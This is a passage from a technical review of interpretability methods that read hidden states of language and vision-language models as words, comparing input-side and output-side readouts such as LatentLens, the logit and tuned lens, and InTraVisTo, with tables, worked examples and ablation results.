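| OLMo with three encoders | 34–62% | about 53–85% |
| Llama-3 with three encoders | 20–50% | about 60–85% |
| Qwen2 with three encoders | below 20% | about 60–85% |
| Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B | 70% for Molmo-72B | 86% and 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | about 11–35% | 55–62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B | about 11–35% | 33–35% |

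The first three rows give ranges across layers, and the others give averages. With 100 patches, a single score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences between layers mean little.

EmbeddingLens scored low on Qwen2's visual tokens, but LatentLens found matching words for most of the same tokens, so the low scores don't show that the tokens lack content. The OLMo scores also contradict the view that visual tokens are meaningless when compared with the vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues started from that view, and write that they should have tested it on several models from the first day. In an early look at OLMo with CLIP, the meaningful neighbours had cosines of about 0.07 to 0.15. The formula for the best chance match gives 0.07 for 50,000 random directions in OLMo's 4,096 dimensions, so a low cosine was no reason to dismiss these neighbours.

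The logit lens returned fitting words less than 25% of the time in early layers for all nine trained pairs, but 60–80% of the time in late layers of the OLMo pairs. At a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned possible continuations such as "es" or "potato". The tuned lens lowered the average from 34.3% to 25.2% in OLMo with CLIP. This is unsurprising because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output at each position, and the model was never trained to produce any particular output at image positions.

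### What the interpretability score measures

Part of LatentLens's lead may come from the words it can return. Its references all come from descriptions of photographs, whereas $W_E$ also contains code fragments, word endings and names. LatentLens also expands a fragment such as "ing" to the full word in the caption, so the judge saw whole words from LatentLens but single tokens from the other two methods. Restricting EmbeddingLens to whole words from the captions would show how much these differences matter.

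The training runs partly answer this question. After 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, LatentLens scored only 12% with the same captions, so picture-related vocabulary alone can't produce a score near 70%. The match with text appeared first at the input. After 1,000 steps, the score was 67% in the first two layers but only 17% in the deeper ones, and by step 6,000 it was about 75% in all layers.

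Krojer and colleagues also retrained OLMo with CLIP in several ways. The last column gives the average number of words that each version shared with the original's top five:

| Change | Interpretable | Words shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| One matrix as the projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 |
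| Task: is an object at the top or bottom? | 38.1% | 0 |

A single matrix worked as well as the three-layer projector, so a linear map is enough to bring the encoder's vectors close to text states. But changing the random seed replaced half the words, mostly with similar ones, so the readout is better evidence for a general concept than for a particular word.

In the last row, where the model learned only to locate objects, the judge still accepted 38% of the tokens, because generic words such as "background" and "upper" fit many images. A patch in any row can therefore count as interpretable even if its words are not specific to it. Comparing each word list with the wrong image would show how often this happens.

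### Why early visual tokens match middle layers

In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the best matches for visual tokens at the input were text states from layer 8, rather than from the earliest layers, where words are least changed. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16 wherever in the network the visual token was. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and found it in all six existing models too, though in Qwen2-VL the jump was only to layer 4. The stored text states began at layer 1, so the candidates included layers 1, 2 and 4 but not the plain input embeddings.

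Their explanation is that a visual token already contains context when it enters the language model. The image encoder mixes information across patches, so the vector for part of a clock can reflect the tower around it. A row of $W_E$ contains no context, and a text token's hidden state acquires it over several layers. The middle-layer state of "clocks" in a caption is therefore a closer counterpart to the visual token than the word's input embedding is.

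Text tokens also change faster than visual tokens. In the frozen language models, the cosine similarity between a text token's hidden state and its own input embedding often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

Vector length may explain much of this difference. Visual token vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less. If the updates are at right angles to a text embedding and three times as long, the earlier formula gives a cosine of 0.32. The same updates to a visual token 30 times as long as the text embedding would give a cosine of 0.995.

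To test the effect of vector length directly, Fan and colleagues multiplied the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 by 0.01 before the first layer. The early layers then changed them much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. The visual tokens' original length therefore seems to help by limiting changes in the early layers that would do more harm than good.

In another experiment, they retrained the model so that visual tokens skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the ordinary model. This independently supports the idea that visual tokens are ready for a later stage of processing. It doesn't show that they must enter at a particular layer, since the differences are small and the retrained projector could adapt to each starting point.

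### Hub neighbours

LatentLens scored much lower in some layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to hub neighbours, a few stored text states that were closest to most visual tokens regardless of the image.

A hub can arise when visual tokens share a large common component. Suppose two visual tokens, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, differ only in the second dimension, and the stored states are $(1, 1)$ for "sky", $(1, -1)$ for "grass" and $(5, 0)$ for an unrelated word. The unrelated word has a cosine of 0.995 with both visual tokens, while "sky" and "grass" reach at most 0.77. The unrelated word therefore ranks first for both tokens, although it has no component in the dimension where they differ.

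The update removes hubs by standardizing each dimension $d$, using separate means and standard deviations for visual tokens $h$ and text states $r$:

$$h'_d = \frac{h_d - \mu_d^{\text{visual}}}{\sigma_d^{\text{visual}}}, \qquad r'_d = \frac{r_d - \mu_d^{\text{text}}}{\sigma_d^{\text{text}}}$$

In the example, subtracting the means is enough. The visual tokens become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and "sky" and "grass" each rank first for one of them with a cosine of 0.6. The unrelated word's cosine drops to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps a few high-variance dimensions from dominating the score.

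With this change, the three models scored roughly 50–80% at all layers. Their earlier low scores were therefore caused by the comparison method, not by a loss of content in the visual tokens. But a match now means that a visual token differs from the average visual token in the same way that a text state differs from the average text state. As with whitening, it no longer shows that the original vectors point the same way.

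Krojer and colleagues computed the means and standard deviations on held-out inputs, so the images under test didn't affect the correction. They haven't reported the same correction for EmbeddingLens, where hubs could also be a problem and might explain part of its low score on Qwen2.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

EmbedLens is the same calculation as EmbeddingLens, but Fan and colleagues also apply it to the average vector of a group of visual tokens, which labels the group with a word. They score the method by checking for the names of annotated objects in COCO, a standard collection of photographs, so no judge has to decide whether a word fits.

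They first grouped the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B, putting two tokens together if their cosine was at least 0.9. Some groups were nearly identical from one image to the next, which led to a division into three kinds:

| Kind | Share of tokens | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | about 10% | nearly the same in every image; unusually long in the vision encoder, or attracting much attention in the language model |
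| Dead | about 30% | nearly the same in every image; little attention; nearest words are fragments or punctuation |
| Alive | about 60% | differ between images; closer to word embeddings |

The nearest words to the two kinds of sink were "igh" and "jav", which have no connection to any image. The language model's sinks were already similar to one another at the input, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 across images. The model's second MLP then turned them towards the state of the start-of-text marker, which attracts attention in the same way.

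To test whether the groups matter, Fan and colleagues removed them before the first layer and ran twelve benchmarks:

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting false descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
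| As many alive tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The model did as well without the sinks and slightly better without the dead tokens, mainly because it located objects more accurately. Removing the same number of alive tokens reduced every score, which supports the claim that image content is concentrated in the alive group. But that test removed about half of the alive tokens, and the average score fell by only 2.6 points, so these tokens must share much of their information.

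The proportions may not apply to newer models. The groups also appeared in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but Fan and colleagues found no comparable repetition in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. They suspect that the repetition comes from LLaVA's CLIP encoder.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that labels can misidentify groups, because a visual token can belong to the group labelled "jav" even if "jav" isn't its nearest word. Sorting LLaVA-1.5's tokens by nearest word, as the original method does for new images, put many of the language model's sinks among the alive tokens. Comparing each token with the average vector of every group, including the alive one, came much closer to the original grouping.

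They also tested the groups with three methods that discard half of the visual tokens to save computation. Exempting alive tokens from removal improved scores by more than 1% with all three. Exempting dead tokens made almost no difference with two of the methods, but gave an average gain of 0.93% with DivPrune, which is designed to keep the most varied tokens. Dead tokens therefore aren't always useless, perhaps because removing many tokens at once changes how attention is distributed among the rest. Kim and colleagues measured such changes, but don't claim that the changes caused the gain.

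### What visual tokens contain before the first layer

Both studies conclude that visual tokens contain recognizable content before the language model processes them. They differ on how well comparison with $W_E$ reveals that content, partly because they use different criteria. Krojer and colleagues required only one of five words to fit the image, even if that word described another part of it. Fan and colleagues also checked whether tokens inside an object's outline had the object's annotated name among their five nearest words. Only about 2% did at the input, and this rose to about 10% after layer 7.

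The share of alive tokens can be much larger than this 2%. A patch of a bus might return "yellow", "wheel" or "window", which fit the image but fail the test for "bus". A token also counts as alive if it differs from the repetitive groups, whether or not it returns a fitting word.

About 60% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are alive. This seems to agree closely with LatentLens, which found 55–62% of visual tokens interpretable on average in the pair of models that includes LLaVA-1.5. But the two figures measure different properties, and neither study checked whether the alive tokens are also the interpretable ones. Krojer and colleagues noticed that tokens without fitting words often shared the same nearest neighbours and lay in the background, so they seem similar to the dead tokens.

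Hub neighbours make such observations harder to interpret. If many visual tokens have the same nearest word, they may be nearly identical, like the dead tokens, or they may differ even though the same hub is nearest to all of them. The readout alone can't distinguish these cases. For dead tokens there is independent evidence, because their vectors are almost the same in every image and the model performs well without them.

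Fan and colleagues also found that one visual token can support several answers. They made images in which an object or character fitted into a single patch. The model recognized six of the objects, and for five of them it also gave the right colour and number. For characters, the colour it gave often came from outside the patch. At a patch with the digit 9, EmbedLens returned words such as "nine" and "number" but no colour, and the model called the digit green, the colour of the area around it. It also answered green when the digit was blue, and its answer changed when the surroundings changed. In this case, the missing colour in the readout correctly indicated that the model didn't get the colour from that patch.

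### From readable content to behaviour

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the words LatentLens finds affect what a model does. They tried removing interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to compare the effect on captions, but considered the results too preliminary to publish. Their other results show that a high share of interpretable tokens doesn't guarantee that a model describes images well. Models with the DINOv2 encoder had visual tokens about as interpretable as the others, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP.

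The removal tests by Neo and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues show effects on behaviour, but removing a token deletes everything it contains. Testing a particular concept requires changing only the part of the vector that represents it.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, did this with attention heads that vision-language models use to read printed words. They summed the matrices that the top 10% of these heads apply to the states they take as input, much as Feucht, Wallace and Bau had done for token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b. Applying this sum, $M$, before the logit lens gave fitting words for visual tokens from the input onwards, including tokens that showed no text. The plain logit lens returned mostly noise there. Early visual tokens thus contain concepts that the model's own heads can extract, even where the tokens' raw directions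 match no output vector.

On the interpretability score, this readout did about as well as LatentLens in three models and 40.5 points better in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Much of that gap may come from hubs, because LLaVA-NeXT-34B is one of the three models with hub neighbours and the description of the comparison doesn't mention standardizing the dimensions.

To edit a concept, Feucht and colleagues applied an approximate inverse of $M$ to a word's output vector, which gave a direction $v$ for that word among the visual tokens. They then replaced one concept with another:

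$$h^{*} = h - \lambda\, v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\lambda\, v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h \cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}$$

If a visual token contains little of the old concept, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the edit barely changes it. Replacing "ant" with "iPod" in one photograph's visual tokens led Qwen3-VL-2B to describe a glossy, reddish-brown iPod resting on a green plant stem, with the colour and background unchanged. On 256 images, such edits worked better than edits that used the output vectors directly.

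This is causal evidence that directions readable as words influence what the model describes. The new concept had to be several times stronger than the old one, possibly because traces of the old concept remained in other directions. The edits also covered every layer, so they can't show that the input content alone determined the description. Nobody has yet made this kind of edit with the words that LatentLens or EmbeddingLens returns.

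## Using input-side and output-side readouts together

For text, unlike for image patches, both readouts have a known target. The input-side readout should match the input token, and the output-side readout should match the model's final prediction. Either readout can mislead when used alone. For example, when the logit lens returns the input token, that token can be mistaken for a prediction.

### Input tokens that look like predictions

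Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the top token in the logit lens was often the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. The lens also gave the input token a very high probability at many positions in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM. Words rarely repeat immediately, so most of these readings were probably traces of the input. Belrose and colleagues illustrate the problem with example texts and don't give an average rate.

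GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B each use the same matrix for input embedding and unembedding, so an unchanged embedding usually scores highest for its own token. The input token stays on top until the layers' updates outweigh it, which happens quickly in GPT-2 but only near layer 17 on average in Gemma-2-2B.

Adding EmbeddingLens doesn't solve the problem in a tied model. A better check is to change the input. If the logit lens returns "cat" at the position of "cat", one can replace the word with "dog" and read the same layer again. If the lens now returns "dog", the reading follows the input. A model about to repeat the word could give the same result, but its final output would then also give "dog" a high probability.

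The tuned lens should remove most of these traces, but it has a different problem in early layers.

### Frequent tokens in early readings

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and applied the tuned lens to four models. They sorted the top token at each layer by how common it is in Wikipedia. In more than 75% of cases, the top token after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the final layer. About 80% of these early top tokens differed from the final prediction.

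Gupta and colleagues describe the early tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context. But a trained lens would also return common tokens if the state contained no usable information at all. Let $p_x$ be the model's final distribution for text $x$. If the lens had to give the same distribution $q$ for every text, its training loss would be lowest when $q$ was the average of the final distributions:

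$$\arg\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x[p_x]$$

Suppose the model gives the comma an average probability of 5%, more than any other token. This lens would rank the comma first for every text. A list of top tokens can therefore greatly exaggerate how dominant common tokens are.

One check by Gupta and colleagues fits this explanation. Averaged over many texts, each token's probability under the tuned lens in early layers of Pythia-6.9B was about the same as in the model's final output. Common tokens therefore ranked first more often without having more probability in total. The researchers also retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, so the effect isn't simply due to how often that word appeared in the lens's training data.

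Neither check shows whether the early guesses come from the hidden state or from the lens's learned offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. One could test this by giving the lens a layer's average hidden state, which contains nothing specific to any text. If the lens returned the same common tokens, they would not be evidence of a guess about the current text.

The plain logit lens gave nearly the opposite result. Tokens outside the thousand most common ones dominated its early readings, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode early layers. An early output-side reading may therefore show common tokens, rare tokens or the input token, depending on the model and the lens. A top-ranked common token is weak evidence that the model has begun to form a specific prediction, and it doesn't show that the input token has become unreadable.

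### The four decoders of InTraVisTo

InTraVisTo, the visualization tool by Brunello and colleagues, puts both kinds of readout into one display. It shows a grid with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer, and fills every cell with the most probable token. Users can decode the state after a layer, the state between attention and MLP, or what either of the two added. They can choose among four decoders:

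- the input embedding matrix $W_E$
- the unembedding matrix $W_U$
- a mixture that shifts from $W_E$ to $W_U$ with depth
- separate readings with both matrices, of which the tool shows the token with the higher probability

The mixture is the default. In a model with 32 layers, its matrix at layer 8 is

$$W^{(8)} = \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{32}\right) W_E^{\top} + \tfrac{8}{32}\, W_U = 0.75\, W_E^{\top} + 0.25\, W_U$$

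Each token's score is therefore three-quarters its input-side score and one-quarter its output-side score. At layer 16, the two scores have equal weight. Mixing them has no effect in a model whose input and output embeddings are tied.

The state $(0.9, 0.4)$ from the earlier worked example shows a weakness of this decoder. Suppose that the layers leave this state completely unchanged:

| Layer | Weight of $W_E$ | Score of "cat" | Score of "sat" | Token shown |
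|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.400 | cat |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.625 | cat |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.850 | sat |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.400 | 1.300 | sat |

The display would switch from "cat" to "sat" at layer 12, even though nothing in the model had changed. A switch in the mixed reading is therefore evidence of a switch in the hidden state only if the separate readings also show it.

The weights also don't guarantee that each matrix has the intended influence. If the output vectors are three times as long as the input vectors, both matrices contribute about equally at layer 8. A token can also score highest in the mixture without scoring highest under either matrix. If "cat" scores 1 with the input matrix and 0 with the output matrix, "sat" scores 0 and 1, and "mat" scores 0.8 with both, then the mixture at layer 16 gives "mat" 0.8 and the other two 0.5 each.

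The mixture compares the state with vectors that the model never uses. If a token's input and output vectors are equally long and orthogonal, as Guha found they largely are in untied models, the mixed vector at layer 8 has a cosine of 0.95 with the input vector and 0.32 with the output vector, so it is mostly an input-side readout. At layer 16, both cosines are 0.71. Such a vector can detect either form of a token but can't distinguish between them.

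The decoder that uses both matrices separately avoids mixed vectors, but probabilities from two tables aren't directly comparable. In the example, after the tool divides the state by its root mean square, the input table gives "cat" 67% and the output table gives "sat" 78%, so the tool shows "sat". If all input vectors were twice as long but had the same directions, "cat" would have 81% and the tool would show it instead. Ranks avoid this problem because doubling every vector in a table doesn't change the order.

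Brunello and colleagues added this decoder because input and output tokens often coexist in the hidden states. They also report that the output token often has a high probability in the first layers. This seems to conflict with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the plain logit lens rarely ranked the final prediction first in the early layers of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. Brunello and colleagues mainly demonstrate the tool and don't count how often either pattern occurs, so a difference in models or a choice of easy examples could explain the conflict.

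### A wrong digit and an injected embedding

The main example in the InTraVisTo paper is an error by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 32-layer model with separate input embedding and output unembedding matrices. Asked to reverse the number 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3.

The probability of the top token usually rises sharply in the last layers, but the grid showed that for the wrong 3 it rose one layer later than for the correct digits and stayed lower. The MLP output in the fourth-last layer decoded to "8", the correct digit, but the state after that layer still decoded to "3". Brunello and colleagues suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to carry it forward.

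This is possible, but the search had many chances to succeed. The tool gives 128 readings for one position, from four kinds of vector in each of 32 layers, and a digit would be likely to appear in the late layers of a digit task. The tool also estimates each component's contribution to the output. It assigned 1.7% to the MLP in question and at least 1.8% to the other components at that layer, a difference too small to explain the error.

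To test the idea, Brunello and colleagues used the tool's injection feature, which exchanges one token's direction for another's:

$$h' = h + (h \cdot \bar e_{\text{old}})(\bar e_{\text{new}} - \bar e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\bar e_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar e_{\text{new}}$ are the two tokens' vectors from the chosen decoder, scaled to length 1. The inner product measures how much of the old token the state contains. The edit subtracts that amount of the old direction and adds the same amount of the new one. For example, if the edit replaces "3" with "8" in a state with components of 2 along "3" and 0.5 along "8", and the two directions are orthogonal, the components become 0 and 2.5. If the directions instead have a cosine of 0.4, a component of 0.8 remains along "3", so swapping similar tokens leaves more of the old one in the state.

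After the exchange of "3" for "8", the model wrote 432348313. The first eight digits were now correct, but the model added another 3 where it should have ended the line. At that position, the states decoded to a line break in lower layers and to a digit from about the depth of the injection upward. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the artificial state disturbed later positions through attention.

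The corrected digit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because adding the direction of "8" to a late state can raise the score of "8" directly, whatever caused the original error. Injecting "7" at the same place would be a useful control. If the model then wrote 7, the injection would determine the output, and its success with "8" would be little evidence of a lost intermediate result.

### Plotting both readings for one position

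Keeping the two readings separate avoids the problems of the mixture. The following procedure works for any single position in a text:

1. Run the model and store the hidden state $h_\ell$ after each layer. Note the input token $i$ and the token $p$ to which the model finally gives the highest probability.
2. At each layer, compute the rank of $i$ among all vocabulary tokens, using cosine similarity with the rows of $W_E$.
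3. At each layer, compute the rank of $p$ with the logit lens.
4. Compute the ranks of the same two tokens at a few hundred unrelated positions, layer by layer, as a baseline.
5. Plot both ranks against depth on a logarithmic scale, together with their baselines.

Written out, the two ranks are

$$r_{\text{in}}(\ell) = 1 + \#\{\,j : \cos(h_\ell, e_j) > \cos(h_\ell, e_i)\,\}$$

$$r_{\text{out}}(\ell) = 1 + \#\{\,j : z_{\ell,j} > z_{\ell,p}\,\}$$

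where $z_{\ell,j}$ is the logit-lens score of token $j$ and $\#$ counts the tokens that meet the condition. The target $p$ is the model's own prediction, whatever word follows in the text, so the output rank always reaches 1 at the final layer.

The baseline matters most when the prediction is a common word. With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that predicted determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took closer to 20 layers. Determiners probably got there earlier partly because "the" often ranks first anyway. A good rank should therefore be high, for example within the top ten, and clearly better than the token's usual rank at that layer. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which a token crossed a given rank, which helps avoid overinterpreting a brief early peak.

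At any layer, the two ranks then fall into one of four cases:

| Input token under $W_E$ | Final prediction under $W_U$ | Likely interpretation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| good rank | poor rank | the input is visible, and any prediction is in a form that $W_U$ can't read | tuned lens |
| poor rank | good rank | the state points towards the output | copy the state into another prompt |
| good rank | good rank | the state contains both, or the two tokens have similar vectors | remove each direction separately |
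| poor rank | poor rank | neither table matches the form of the state | context-free states, probes or free-text methods |

Lopardo and colleagues showed that the shared matrix in tied models is biased towards the output role. In these models, related tokens such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" can both rank well because of a single component, so it helps to check the cosine between the vectors of $i$ and $p$ before interpreting the third row. If the model predicts that the input token will repeat, the two targets are the same and the procedure can't separate them in a tied model.

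### Following up each case

An **input-only** result is expected in early layers, but it doesn't show that prediction hasn't started, because the tuned lens can reveal a prediction that the output table can't decode directly. To count as evidence, the predicted token has to rank higher under the tuned lens at this position than at unrelated positions, for the same reasons that apply to common tokens.

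The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is another option, but its readings in early layers are often noisy. *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) proposes changes to the backward pass, which measures how a small change in the state affects later ones, and reports clearer results in those layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a further version, the J++ lens. They cluster the states at each layer, estimate the effect of small changes separately for each cluster, and combine the results with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. They call the work preliminary, but the J++ lens was better than both earlier versions at finding intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

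When only the output rank is good, the state points towards the prediction, but later layers could still change the result. To test this, Gupta and colleagues took the state from which Pythia-6.9B would answer a question about a film review's sentiment and inserted it, at the same layer, into a multiple-choice prompt. When they did this after an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. From a certain depth onward, it answered "positive" or "negative", so the inserted state determined the kind of answer.

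The tuned lens predicted this depth well in three of the four models. In Llama-3-8B it placed the change too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, ranked among the top tokens. Copying the state is therefore a useful check even when the lens result is clear.

If the input rank drops right after the first layer, the model may have rewritten the token, and the token's effective embedding is a better reference. When Belrose and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Pythia-6.9B, removing the first did serious damage, but removing any other barely changed the model's perplexity. This is compatible with a first layer that prepares tokens for all the later ones, although it doesn't show exactly what the layer adds.

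**Both.** If the two tokens have clearly different vectors, the state probably contains a component of each. To find out whether the model uses them, remove one direction at a time and compare the final outputs. Belrose and colleagues recommend replacing the component with its average instead of setting it to zero. For a direction $v$ of length 1, this gives

$$h' = h + \big((\bar h - h)\cdot v\big)\, v$$

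where $\bar h$ is the average state over many texts. If every state has a component of about 10 along $v$, later layers may depend on that value as a constant. Setting it to zero could then do great damage even though the direction says nothing about the particular text. Replacing it with the average removes only what distinguishes this state from others.

In a late layer, removing the input direction is more informative than removing the output direction, which will lower the prediction's score almost automatically. If the prediction becomes much less likely without the input direction, the model still depended on that direction, as in the example of "Barack" and "Obama". If nothing changes, the model may not be using the trace at that layer, or it may have a second copy.

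Belrose and colleagues used similar removals to test the tuned lens. At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens and then removed them from the model. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This supports using the tuned lens to choose which directions to test, though a strong correlation across many directions doesn't guarantee that a particular one influences the model.

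If **neither** readout gives a recognizable token, the middle-layer state may represent a whole word made of several pieces, or something that no single token expresses. Both readouts look only for single vocabulary tokens. The post *interpreting GPT* predicted that the states would hold information that scores over tokens can't reveal. Context-free states and trained probes can test whether the input token survives in another form, and LatentLens can match the state with words in context.

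Newer methods translate hidden states into free text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, sees a growing need for tools that inspect internal states directly, because more capable models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a state and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers check important findings with other methods. Replacing the input token at a single position and generating a new description would show whether the description depends on that token or only on the surrounding passage.
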